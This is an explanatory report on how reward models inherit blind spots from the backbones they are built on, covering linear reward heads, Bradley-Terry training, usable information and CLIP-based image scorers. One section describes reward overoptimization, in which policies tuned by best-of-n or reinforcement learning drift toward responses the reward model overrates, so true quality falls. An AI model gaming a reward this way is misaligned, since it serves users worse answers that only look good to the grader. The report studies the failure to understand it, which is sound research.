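# Why reward models inherit the blind spots of the representations they are built on

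## What is a reward model, and what does it take from the model it is built on?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, meant to track how good the response is. Companies that train chatbots use reward models as a stand-in for human judgement. People compare some pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and it then grades the many answers that people don't have time to read. The language model that writes those answers is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. A judge is any model that scores the policy's answers, including reward models and ordinary language models prompted to grade them.

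Developers almost always build a reward model from an existing language model (the base model). They usually replace the part that predicts the next word with a small scoring layer. This layer's only input is the numbers that the rest of the network computes from the text. If those numbers do not distinguish a good answer from a bad one, the score cannot either.

Most reward models are built on networks from a few model families, so an error in one of those networks could turn up in many reward models. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that in December 2024, more than half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, were built on versions of Meta's Llama 3. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that 16 of the top 20 shared either a base model or very similar training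 data.

### Backbone, hidden state and head

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model as having two parts. The backbone, which makes up nearly all of the model, is a deep network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a list of numbers at each position, called the hidden state h. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small model often used in experiments, h has 2,048 coordinates. The other part is a matrix that converts h into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which the model uses to predict the next token.

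To make a reward model, a developer throws that matrix away and attaches a head. In the simplest and commonest case the head is a vector u with one weight per coordinate, plus a constant b:

r = u·h + b

The reward is a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates and nothing more. On Llama-3.2-1B such a head has 2,049 parameters, on top of a backbone with roughly a billion. (A language model can also act as an "implicit" reward model, through the probabilities it assigns to a response, with no separate head at all.)

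The backbone produces a hidden state at every token, but the head normally uses only the last one. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so only the final position can reflect the whole response. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe as discarding the outputs at all other positions. The score for a thousand-word essay is therefore computed from a single vector, which the backbone originally learned to produce in order to predict the next token.

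### How a pair of answers becomes a training signal

The training data consist of prompts with two responses each, one that the annotator chose and one that the annotator rejected. To connect these choices to rewards, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It sets the probability that the chosen response wins at

p = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

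Suppose the chosen response has reward 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model assigns the annotator's choice a probability p of σ(0.8), or about 0.69. The Bradley-Terry loss is −ln p, here about 0.37. If the rewards were swapped, p would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Equal rewards give a p of 0.5 and a loss of ln 2, about 0.693. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss.

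The formula uses only differences between rewards, so the constant b cancels. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that even adding a different constant for every prompt would not change the loss. A reward of 1.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and comparing it with the reward for an answer to another prompt does not show which answer is better.

The same cancellation limits what the head can learn. For a single pair, a training step moves u in the direction (1 − p)(h_chosen − h_rejected), so anything the two hidden states have in common drops out. The factor 1 − p is 0.31 in the example, and it shrinks towards zero as the model assigns a higher probability to the right choice. If a property is the same in the chosen and rejected responses of every pair, the head learns nothing about it.

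Researchers usually grade a reward model by its accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher reward, with ties counting half. This tests the model only on responses that were already collected, but problems arise when a system searches for responses with high rewards.

### What a search for high reward finds

Developers put a reward model to work in two main ways. In best-of-n, the policy writes n responses to the same prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest reward; the policy itself stays as it was. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy's weights so that high-reward responses become more probable. The usual objective is

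average reward − λ · KL(policy ‖ starting policy),

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has drifted from its starting point, and λ sets the price of drifting. Best-of-n causes drift too, but a bounded amount: at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16.

A response can earn a high reward because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and both procedures favour it either way. A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes this concrete. The policy has three possible responses to a prompt:

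| Response | Chance per sample | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward model correctly ranks A above B, and a test on ordinary samples would rarely include C. A single sample has an average true quality of 0.74. Best-of-4 raises the average to 0.84, because the four samples usually include A and the model picks it over B. With best-of-100, C appears in 87% of sets and the model picks it whenever it appears, so the average falls to 0.47, far below the average with no selection.

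Reinforcement learning produces the same result. Multiplying each response's starting probability by e^(r/λ) and rescaling gives the policy that maximises the objective above. Lowering λ from 0.02 to 0.005 raises C's share from 10% to 69% and reduces average quality from 0.85 to 0.55.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model as the ground truth, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. The gold score rose and then fell under both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, it followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, so it peaks at d = α/(2β).

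The drop also appears when checkable answers replace the gold model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) ran best-of-n on grade-school maths problems with a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy and an open reward model. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% by n = 512. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. They attribute the drop to atypical responses, unlike anything in the reward model's training data. A larger n brings in more of these responses, and some score well through superficial features.

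How soon the fall begins depends on the spread of the scores as well as their averages. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the top-scoring correct answer and the top-scoring wrong one. Assume that both groups' rewards follow bell curves, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If wrong answers score lower on average but vary more, their maximum catches up at around

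n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1.0 and 1.4, the crossover comes at about 23 samples. This condition also arises in practice. When Yano and colleagues scored large pools of responses with six recent reward models, correct answers had the higher mean, and wrong answers often had the larger variance.

Eisenstein and colleagues, who studied ensembles (several reward models that score together), call the relation between policy and reward model "semi-adversarial". The KL penalty limits the damage but doesn't make any reward more accurate. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it acted like stopping the training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the penalty as a last-resort hedge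 for the same reason, and adds that some recent large training runs have omitted it. Where the errors come from depends partly on which weights the developer trained.

### Which weights the training changes

Freezing the backbone and training only the head is the option that takes the least computation. *OR Else* (2026), for instance, used 8,000 preference pairs to train a two-layer network of about a million parameters on top of a frozen Llama-3.2-1B. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) describes this approach as common when computing power or data are scarce, or as a baseline before trying a method that takes more computation.

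Low-rank adapters (LoRA) keep the original weights fixed but add a correction to each of several selected weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 32,768 adjustable numbers, compared with 4.2 million in the full matrix. The reward model in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) combines such an adapter with a new linear scoring layer. Full fine-tuning changes every weight in both the backbone and the head, as in *CRISP* (2026), a project on cultural propriety that started from two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.

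With a frozen backbone, preference training does not change the hidden state for a given text and only learns how to weight its coordinates. Adapters and full fine-tuning can also change the hidden state. This seems to help. In *Less is Enough* (2026), adapters gave consistently larger gains on RewardBench than training the head alone. But a higher average does not show which errors went away, or whether the backbone acquired anything new or only rearranged what it had.

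### Why developers borrow the backbone

Reward models are built on pretrained language models mostly because preference data is so much smaller than pretraining data. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a first pretraining stage of more than 30 trillion tokens and a second of about 5 trillion. Preference sets typically hold between tens of thousands and a million pairs. Liu and colleagues trained on 26 million curated pairs, drawn from what was, to their knowledge, the largest curated preference collection at the time. Even at a generous thousand tokens per pair, that is less than a thousandth of the pretraining text. Each label records only which of two responses is preferred, so it carries at most one bit, and the labels on all 26 million pairs come to about three megabytes.

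Preference data can indicate which of the things a backbone already represents should count in a response's favour. Three megabytes of it is too little to teach a network English, arithmetic and facts such as the capital of Mongolia. Fairly few labels are needed before training starts to work. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons and improved steadily above that number.

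Further labels then improve the policy slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a ceiling on how much true quality a policy can gain from M comparisons by any method. The ceiling grows roughly as the square root of log M, so going from a thousand pairs to a million raises it by a factor of about 1.4. The derivation treats the qualities of different responses as independent draws, which leaves out everything a backbone encodes about how responses resemble one another. Still, the curve fitted well when they trained Qwen3 reward models on 600 to 300,000 pairs (R² between 0.95 and 0.99), although for the smallest model a log M curve fitted about equally well.

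### Three kinds of blind spot

A blind spot is a difference in quality that a judge fails to score. When the reward is u·h + b, the cause can be what information h contains, how h encodes it, or u.

The first kind of blind spot is missing content. For example, someone might ask when the last bus leaves a village, and the two candidate answers might be 22:40 and 23:10. The hidden states will differ because the digits differ. But if the timetable wasn't in the backbone's training data, nothing in those states depends on which time is right, so no head, however complex, can determine from them which answer is better.

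In other cases the information is present but a linear head cannot read it. Suppose a good reply matches the tone of the message: formal to formal, chatty to chatty. Suppose also that one coordinate of h records the message's tone and another the reply's tone, and that no coordinate records whether they match. Both candidate replies answer the same message, so the message's coordinate cancels. That leaves the weight on the reply's tone, which is one fixed number. If it is positive, the reward favours formal replies to everybody; if negative, chatty replies to everybody. No setting gets both kinds of message right. (A real backbone may well compute the match by itself, and then a linear head has no difficulty.)

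Finally, the hidden state may encode the difference between two replies, but the head may give that difference the wrong weight or none. Suppose a customer asks about a refund deadline, and a warm, detailed reply gives the wrong date while a curt one gives the right date. Even if the hidden state clearly marks the error, the wrong reply can score higher when most chosen responses in the training set were warm and detailed. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes this failure, in which Bradley-Terry training can raise the weight on detail or politeness everywhere, even where they are irrelevant. The weight on correctness may also stay at its random initial value if no training pair compared a right deadline with a wrong one.

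These failures look alike from outside because the worse answer ties or wins in each, but they need different repairs. The bus question needs a new source of information, such as another backbone, more pretraining, or the timetable pasted into the prompt. The tone question needs a more flexible head, or training that changes the backbone until the match has its own coordinate. With a frozen backbone and a linear head, even a million extra preference pairs would not help. Extra pairs may well fix the refund question, provided they set warmth against correctness.

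## Which features can a reward head read from a hidden state?

When the backbone is frozen, training can change only u and b in the reward head, r = u·h + b. No choice of u or b can give different rewards to two responses with the same hidden state h.

### Near-identical states get near-identical scores

Two responses with the same hidden state get the same reward from every head, linear or not. If the two states differ slightly, b cancels and the rewards differ by u·(h₁ − h₂). A dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

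|r₁ − r₂| ≤ ‖u‖ · ‖h₁ − h₂‖.

If a head has ‖u‖ = 2 and two states are 0.05 apart, their rewards differ by at most 0.1. The Bradley-Terry probability that the better response wins is then at most σ(0.1), or about 0.525, and it reaches that bound only if u points exactly along the difference between the states.

A gap of 0.1 can still have the right sign, so the head can rank two close states correctly, but small disturbances can reverse the ranking. A longer u would widen the gap, but a 90% probability needs a gap of 2.2 and therefore a ‖u‖ of at least 44. The same head could then give two states 5 apart rewards that differ by as much as 220, whether or not the difference between the states has anything to do with quality.

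Pairs with close hidden states also get little training. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai et al., 2025) shows that the size of a Bradley-Terry update depends on how wrong the model is about a pair and how far apart the pair's hidden states are. A step with learning rate η adds η(1 − p)(h_chosen − h_rejected) to the head's weight vector u, which widens that pair's own reward gap by η(1 − p)‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖². If the model is equally wrong about two pairs, one 0.05 apart and the other 5 apart, the close pair's gap widens by a ten-thousandth as much.

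The closest pairs on RewardBench were in the Reasoning category, which includes many code comparisons. In one, the task is to write a function that returns the largest prime factor of n, where n is not prime. The wrong answer differs from the right one by a single character, which makes it test whether n is prime instead of whether a candidate divisor j is prime. Since n is never prime, the wrong function always returns 1, yet a reward model trained with the standard loss preferred it.

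Xie and colleagues then reweighted the loss so that close pairs counted for more. Across two backbones and two datasets, accuracy on Reasoning rose by 3 to 8 points, while accuracy elsewhere rose or fell by less. They trained the whole network in these runs, so the result does not isolate the effect of the head. It does suggest that the standard loss under-trained some distinctions the network could make. The network still failed to make others. On the code pairs of RM-Bench, a harder test, accuracy was about 50% with either loss, which is no better than guessing.

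### Present but not linearly readable

In the tone-matching example, a linear head could not read a feature that was present in h. The same thing can happen when both coordinates describe the answer, even if the states are far apart. Suppose a good answer is confident when the evidence is strong and hedged when it is weak. Let coordinate a be +1 for a confident answer and −1 for a hedged one, and coordinate b be +1 if the evidence for the answer's claim is strong and −1 if it is weak. Quality is then the product ab.

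| a (confidence) | b (support) | Quality ab | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | w_a + w_b |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −w_a − w_b |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | w_a − w_b |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −w_a + w_b |

There are four ways to pair a good answer with a bad one. The first good answer scores higher than the first bad one only if w_b is positive, and the second good answer scores higher than the second bad one only if w_b is negative. Of the other two pairs, one requires w_a to be positive and the other requires it to be negative. So any linear head that produces no ties ranks exactly two of the four pairs correctly. If the four pairs are equally common, training moves both weights towards zero, and the average loss never falls below ln 2, the loss for a head that gives every answer the same score.

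If we add a third coordinate equal to ab, a head with weight 1 on it and 0 on the others gives every good answer a score of 1 and every bad answer −1, so it ranks all four pairs correctly. The new coordinate adds no information, since it can be computed from the first two, but it puts that information in a form that a weighted sum can use.

This kind of failure is harder to notice when h has thousands of coordinates. If a training set has no more pairs than h has coordinates, and no pair's difference in h is a weighted sum of the others, then some weight vector u gives every chosen response a reward exactly 1 above its rejected partner, even if the labels were assigned by coin flip. A linear head on the 2,048 coordinates of Llama-3.2-1B could therefore fit 2,000 random labels perfectly, so testing on unseen pairs is the only way to tell whether the head has found a feature or memorised the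 training set.

### Directions that training never touches

The training data restrict u as well. Write d for a pair's difference h_chosen − h_rejected. Each step adds η(1 − p)d to u, so after T steps of gradient descent

u_T = u_0 + η₁(1 − p₁)d₁ + … + η_T(1 − p_T)d_T.

If a direction v is perpendicular to every d, all the added terms vanish from the product with v, and v·u_T = v·u_0.

Training changes u only within the span of the differences, which is the set of all their weighted sums. With 500 pairs and 2,048 coordinates, u keeps its initial weight along at least 1,548 independent directions.

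Suppose that no response in the training set cites a source, and that the backbone represents invented citations along a direction perpendicular to every training difference. Training then leaves the head's weight on that direction at its random starting value. A test on similar pairs would not reveal this, but if a policy begins to invent citations, the reward model will give them a small, arbitrary bonus or penalty. A developer can avoid this by starting the head's weight vector u at zero, or by using weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The head would then ignore invented citations, although it should penalize them.

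Exact perpendicularity is the extreme case. The direction for invented citations may, for example, overlap with the one for detailed answers, in which case it picks up some of the weight that training put on detail. Razin and colleagues show that training changes the reward of an unseen response mainly through such relations between hidden states. With 100,000 pairs, the differences may well span the whole space, but a direction still gains little weight if the differences along it are tiny or point both ways equally often.

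The derivation covers plain gradient descent, with or without momentum. Adam, a widely used optimiser, rescales the step for each coordinate separately. If the first pair has d = (1, 0.1), gradient descent moves u along (1, 0.1), while Adam's first step is roughly along (1, 1), which lies outside the span. Adam can therefore put weight on directions the data give no evidence about. If a coordinate is equal within every pair, its gradient is still zero, so only weight decay changes its weight.

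### Does the hidden state keep the whole text?

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) argues that hidden states keep all the information in the text, whereas this report has so far allowed for some to be missing. The paper proves that in a standard decoder-only transformer, the design behind most chatbots, two different texts have different hidden states at the last token with probability one over the random starting weights. The theorem assumes smooth activation functions and a finite number of gradient steps.

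The proof treats the squared distance between two texts' hidden states as a function of the network's weights. This function is analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw of weights hits with probability zero. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two texts different hidden states. They then show that gradient steps cannot map a region of positive volume into the set of weights where the two hidden states are equal.

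A search of real models for collisions (different prompts with the same hidden state) found none in about 5 billion comparisons among 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and other sources. The smallest distance between two prompts was 0.62 in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B and 1.27 in that of Mistral-7B. A head with ‖u‖ = 2 could give states 0.62 apart rewards that differ by up to 1.24, which corresponds to a preference probability of 0.78. So the distance bound does little to limit how well a head can distinguish ordinary, unrelated texts. Two answers to the same question that differ in one character may be much closer together than 0.62.

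Nikolaou and colleagues support the word "invertible" in their title with an algorithm that recovers a text exactly from its hidden states. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without an error. The algorithm works through the text one token at a time and needs the hidden state at every position, but a reward head usually gets only the last one. The theorem implies that this last state identifies the text in principle, but they leave recovering the text from it efficiently to future work.

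Two hidden states can differ but still be too close for a reward head to separate. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove that, under an assumption about how the model encodes position, repeating a sequence's last token once changes the final state by an arbitrarily small amount as the sequence grows. In Gemma 7B, the final states for a string of ones and the same string with an extra one were nearly indistinguishable at machine precision by about 50 tokens. Random digits delayed the effect, and commas after every third digit kept the states well apart.

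The two results are compatible because a distance can shrink towards zero without ever reaching it. But rounding can make close values identical. In bfloat16, a number format common in language models, the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so a computer would store both 1.001 and 1.003 as 1. Nikolaou and colleagues also found no collisions when they stored the weights at low precision, but they sampled ordinary text and did not look for long repetitive strings. Near-collisions are therefore a real risk for a judge that has to check a count or a long run of repeated symbols, but probably a small one for most prose.

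In all other cases, the objection is right that the last hidden state nearly always contains enough information to identify the text, but a reward model can use only what a head of limited capacity can learn to extract from that state with a limited number of labels. The raw text contains the same information, yet no weighted sum of its character codes would measure helpfulness.

### Usable information

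Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn this into a definition. Choose a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear ones. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average log loss that any member of V can achieve when it predicts Y from X, and let H_V(Y) be the lowest it can achieve without seeing X. The usable information from X to Y is the difference:

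I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. With a smaller V, it can be far lower. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so it has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text. For a reader with ordinary language skills and no key, its usable information is close to zero.

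In the example with confidence and support, suppose good and bad answers are equally common, so there is one bit of uncertainty about quality before anything is read from the state. With a linear reader, one bit of uncertainty remains after reading a and b, so the usable information is zero. An unrestricted reader gets the full bit from a and b, and a linear reader does too once the state includes ab as a coordinate.

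Processing data can never increase mutual information, but it can increase usable information. Decrypting a message does this, and so does computing ab from a and b. The hidden state h cannot contain more information about a response than the response itself, but a backbone can make that information easier for a reward head to use. A backbone can also keep every word of a response and still leave some aspect of its quality in a form that a linear head cannot use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes this situation, in which a strongly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

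Hidden states also contain much more information than any single output shows. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models an image and asked whether it contained a certain object. Linear probes recovered nearly every attribute of the scene from the hidden states, including attributes not mentioned in the question. The models' scores for "Yes" and "No" retained mainly the information that affected the answer. Those two scores are linear readouts of the final hidden state, much as a reward is.

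A reward head drawn from a richer family V can use more of what the hidden state contains, but it needs more labels to tell a real pattern from an accidental one. Xu and colleagues bound the error in an estimate of usable information from N examples. One term measures how flexible V is, meaning how well its members can fit random noise, and the other depends on how certain the estimate has to be. Both terms typically shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so halving the bound takes four times as many examples.

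### Would a bigger head help?

A head with two layers and a nonlinear function between them can solve the product problem. One common choice is SiLU(x) = x·σ(x). The score

SiLU(a + b) + SiLU(−a − b)

is about 1.52 when a and b match and 0 when they don't, so two hidden units are enough. The same head solves the tone-matching problem, because the message's tone now changes how the reply's tone counts.

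In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested heads of different depths on a reward model for answers about images. They used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL as the backbone and about 200,000 preference pairs. The table gives accuracy on two benchmarks.

| Layers in head | Activation | VL-Reward Bench | MM-RLHF-Reward Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 71.2% | 87.1% |
| 2 | none | 71.7% | 90.0% |
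| 2 | Tanh | 74.8% | 90.1% |
| 2 | SiLU | 76.5% | 92.9% |
| 3 | SiLU | 71.4% | 90.6% |
| 4 | SiLU | 69.1% | 88.2% |
| 5 | SiLU | 73.5% | 88.8% |

Replacing one linear layer with two layers and a SiLU between them raises the score by 5.3 points on the first benchmark and 5.8 on the second. Two linear layers with nothing between them multiply out to a single linear layer, so the head in the second row of the table covers exactly the same scoring functions as the head in the first. It still scored 2.9 points higher on the second benchmark, so half of the gain there must come from a change in how training proceeds, or from chance, rather than from the head's new ability to combine features.

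Results from deeper heads support the same conclusion. A three-layer head can closely approximate anything a two-layer head computes, yet it lost the two-layer head's entire gain on VL-Reward Bench. Most of that gain had come from one category, in which the model must catch descriptions of things that aren't in the image. Accuracy there rose from 67.4% with one layer to 79.7% with two layers and SiLU, then fell to 67.2% with three. The backbone could supply the same information in each case. Whether training finds that information seems to depend on details that nobody can yet predict from theory.

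Results on other tasks are mixed. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) trained heads to judge whether a peer reviewer's question shows effort, cites evidence and engages with the paper. On a frozen 20-billion-parameter backbone, an ordinary multi-layer head reached an average accuracy of 62%, and a head built from small transformer layers reached 69%. Pooling the hidden states of the last 50 tokens raised these figures to 65% and 72%. Also training the backbone added only a point or two. With only 572 annotated questions, the small differences are weak evidence, but the choice of head clearly mattered more than training the backbone.

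*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) found no clear advantage for nonlinear probes over linear ones, though it studied value probes, which estimate how much reward a model's response will earn, rather than reward heads. On hidden states from Qwen3-4B, a linear probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.834 with the true values, while seven nonlinear probes with one to nine layers reached between 0.754 and 0.814. The best nonlinear probe had a slightly smaller average error than the linear probe, so the two kinds were close overall. Presumably the backbone had already put most of what matters for this task into linear form.

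Some problems remain however large the head is. If rounding makes two states identical, every head gives them the same score. If the backbone never learned when the last bus leaves, a larger head could reward the correct time only by memorizing the timetable from the preference data, one departure at a time. A larger head also trains on the same labels, so if no pair set warmth against accuracy, the labels won't train it to stop rewarding warmth.

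In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared reward heads trained on fixed hidden states from Gemma 2B with reward models that also adapted the backbone. The heads were small neural networks and decision-tree models, both nonlinear. The experiments used between 500 and 10,000 preference pairs, with between about 5% and 45% of the labels corrupted. When labels were few or very noisy, the heads on fixed states did as well as the adapted models or better. On judgements of harmlessness, they kept up with the adapted models in all conditions. On helpfulness, the adapted models gained more from additional and cleaner labels and came to outperform the heads. Because the heads were already nonlinear, the bottleneck on helpfulness is more likely the fixed hidden state, which adapting the backbone can improve when there are enough good labels.

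## What happens when the backbone never encoded the difference?

Reward models for images provide the clearest tests of missing content, because an image encoder has to discard detail. CLIP, a widely used model that OpenAI released in 2021, takes a picture as 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 colour values, and its large version turns them into 768 numbers. A continuous function that reduces the dimension this much must map some different inputs to the same output. The theorem about hidden states that identify their text doesn't apply here, since it covers discrete tokens. For a reward model, it matters which differences the encoder loses.

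### How CLIP learns to match pictures with captions

CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Both return vectors of length 1, and the score for an image and a caption is their dot product. Training uses batches of images with their captions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training*, write the loss for image i as

−ln [ e^(u_i·v_i/τ) / Σ_j e^(u_i·v_j/τ) ],

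where u_i is the image's vector, v_j is the vector of caption j, and the temperature τ sets how much the closest competitors count. A second term does the same for each caption against all the images.

Suppose an image shows two dogs facing left, and the other captions in the batch describe unrelated things such as a bridge or a wedding cake. The word "dogs" is enough to pick out the right caption. The number of dogs and the way they face would matter only if the batch also contained a caption like "one dog facing right", which a random batch rarely does. Word order is rarely needed either, because few batches contain the same words in two different orders.

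Once CLIP's encoders can tell dogs from cakes, a batch that requires only that distinction provides little further training signal. Wang and colleagues show that the gradient from a wrong caption shrinks at least as fast as e^(−Δ/τ), where Δ is the right caption's lead in similarity score and τ is the temperature. With τ = 0.01 and a lead of 0.1, that factor is about 0.00005. The loss doesn't prevent CLIP from encoding counts or orientation, but most batches don't train it to.

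### Pictures that CLIP places close together

In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Tong and colleagues looked for the resulting gaps. They searched two large image collections for pairs of images whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. They called these CLIP-blind pairs. For 150 of them, they wrote questions about the visible difference, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so guessing scores 25%.

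People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which connect CLIP's image encoder to a language model, scored below 25%. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading model for images, did better than guessing but trailed people by more than 50 points. Tong and colleagues also sorted the questions into nine visual patterns. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP tended to fail on the same patterns as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7, though nine patterns are a small sample.

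Larger encoders helped only somewhat. On a version of the test that asks a model to match two images to two captions, the original CLIP scored 19.3%, and a variant with higher image resolution scored 20.0%. The best of the ten encoders reached 39.3%, and one with 5 billion parameters reached 33.3%. Performance clearly improved with scale on only two patterns, colour and condition. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues retrained a CLIP model of the original size with an improved recipe, and it scored 24.2%.

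These results don't establish that the differences are missing from CLIP's vectors. Two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.95 are about 0.32 apart, so the distance bound would let a head with ‖u‖ = 2 give the two images rewards that differ by as much as 0.63. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) adds that two images with different labels can be justifiably close because they share so much else. The pairs were also hand-picked because CLIP failed on them, so the scores are weak evidence of how often it fails on ordinary images.

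### Left and right survive in the patches

*Readout Blindness* (Li, Du and colleagues, October 2026) separates what an encoder retains from what its score uses. The test gave models an image and two captions that differed in which object they placed on the left. CLIP chose the correct caption 49.6% of the time, and SigLIP2, a newer encoder of the same type, did so 50.0% of the time.

They then left both encoders unchanged and read their patch features, the vectors for small squares of the image. Their method matches each noun to the patches most similar to it, computes the average position of those patches, and checks which object is further left. Without any training, it reached 90.5% with CLIP and 92.1% with SigLIP2. When they substituted unrelated images, accuracy fell to about 49%, so the captions alone weren't enough to find the answer. By contrast, on another test, where the captions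 swap who does what to whom, LLaVA-1.5 scored 93% with the right image and still scored 89% with an unrelated one.

CLIP therefore does encode where the objects are, but its usual score combines the patches into one vector, which loses the direction or makes it unreadable. Recent chat models instead feed image features into a language model and do much better. On the same left/right test, LLaVA-1.5 scored 65.7% and Qwen3.6-27B, released in 2026, scored 89.7%. Gaps remain on tasks chosen to expose them. In *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 66% and 84%, depending on the group of tasks.

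### Captions as bags of words

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022), by Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, drew attention to a related failure. Given an image of an orange square and a blue triangle, CLIP often scores the caption "a blue square and an orange triangle" above the correct one, as if a caption were an unordered collection of words.

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, reproduced this on three sets of synthetic scenes, where CLIP picked the right caption 50% to 56% of the time. They then trained linear probes on the image vectors alone to identify an attribute, such as colour, of a given object in a two-object scene. The probes were right at least 95% of the time on attribute-object combinations held out of training. Probes on the text vectors were almost perfect.

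A probe that can detect which two attributes are present, but not which object has which, is right half the time, so the 12% expected from random guessing among eight attributes is too low a baseline. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore also trained encoders to register attributes without tying them to objects. Probes on those encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for text, so the evidence is strong for images and weaker for text.

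If both vectors contain the pairing, the problem is how the score compares them. A dot product multiplies each coordinate of the image vector by the same coordinate of the text vector, so a feature that the two encoders store along different directions contributes nothing. Koishigarina and colleagues froze both encoders, trained a single matrix A, and replaced u·v with u·(Av). The new score matched attributes to objects better on several benchmarks of real photographs.

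### Preference scorers built on CLIP and BLIP

Developers of image generators use reward models too. Several popular ones started from image-text models, including PickScore and HPSv2, which started from CLIP, and ImageReward, which started from BLIP. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) reports that PickScore was trained on over 500,000 images with users' choices, HPSv2 on 798,000 preferences, and ImageReward on 137,000 preference samples. PickScore keeps CLIP's design, so its reward is the dot product of a prompt vector and an image vector. In the formula r = u·h + b, the text encoder supplies a new u for every prompt.

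*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these scorers have CLIP's weaknesses. It compared the rewards for a correct and an incorrect prompt on the same image, so that a prettier image couldn't decide the result. Guessing scores 50%.

| Scorer | Backbone | Position (What'sUp) | Composition (Winoground) | Counting (CV-Bench) | Counting (CountBench) |
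|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | – | 48.9% | 55.4% | 57.8% | 82.6% |
| PickScore | CLIP | 50.6% | 54.6% | 52.8% | 73.8% |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 50.0% | 54.2% | 56.2% | 79.9% |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 52.0% | 56.8% | 55.6% | 63.4% |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2.5-VL | 85.9% | 66.9% | 62.7% | 87.2% |

After training on hundreds of thousands of human choices, the two CLIP-based scorers were still at chance on position, as CLIP was. On counting, all four older scorers did poorly on one test but well above chance on the other, so they must have some information about number. They also scored 82% to 96% when the wrong prompt only added an object or attribute. These tests don't cover everything in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, and no published test appears to run the scorers on its CLIP-blind pairs.

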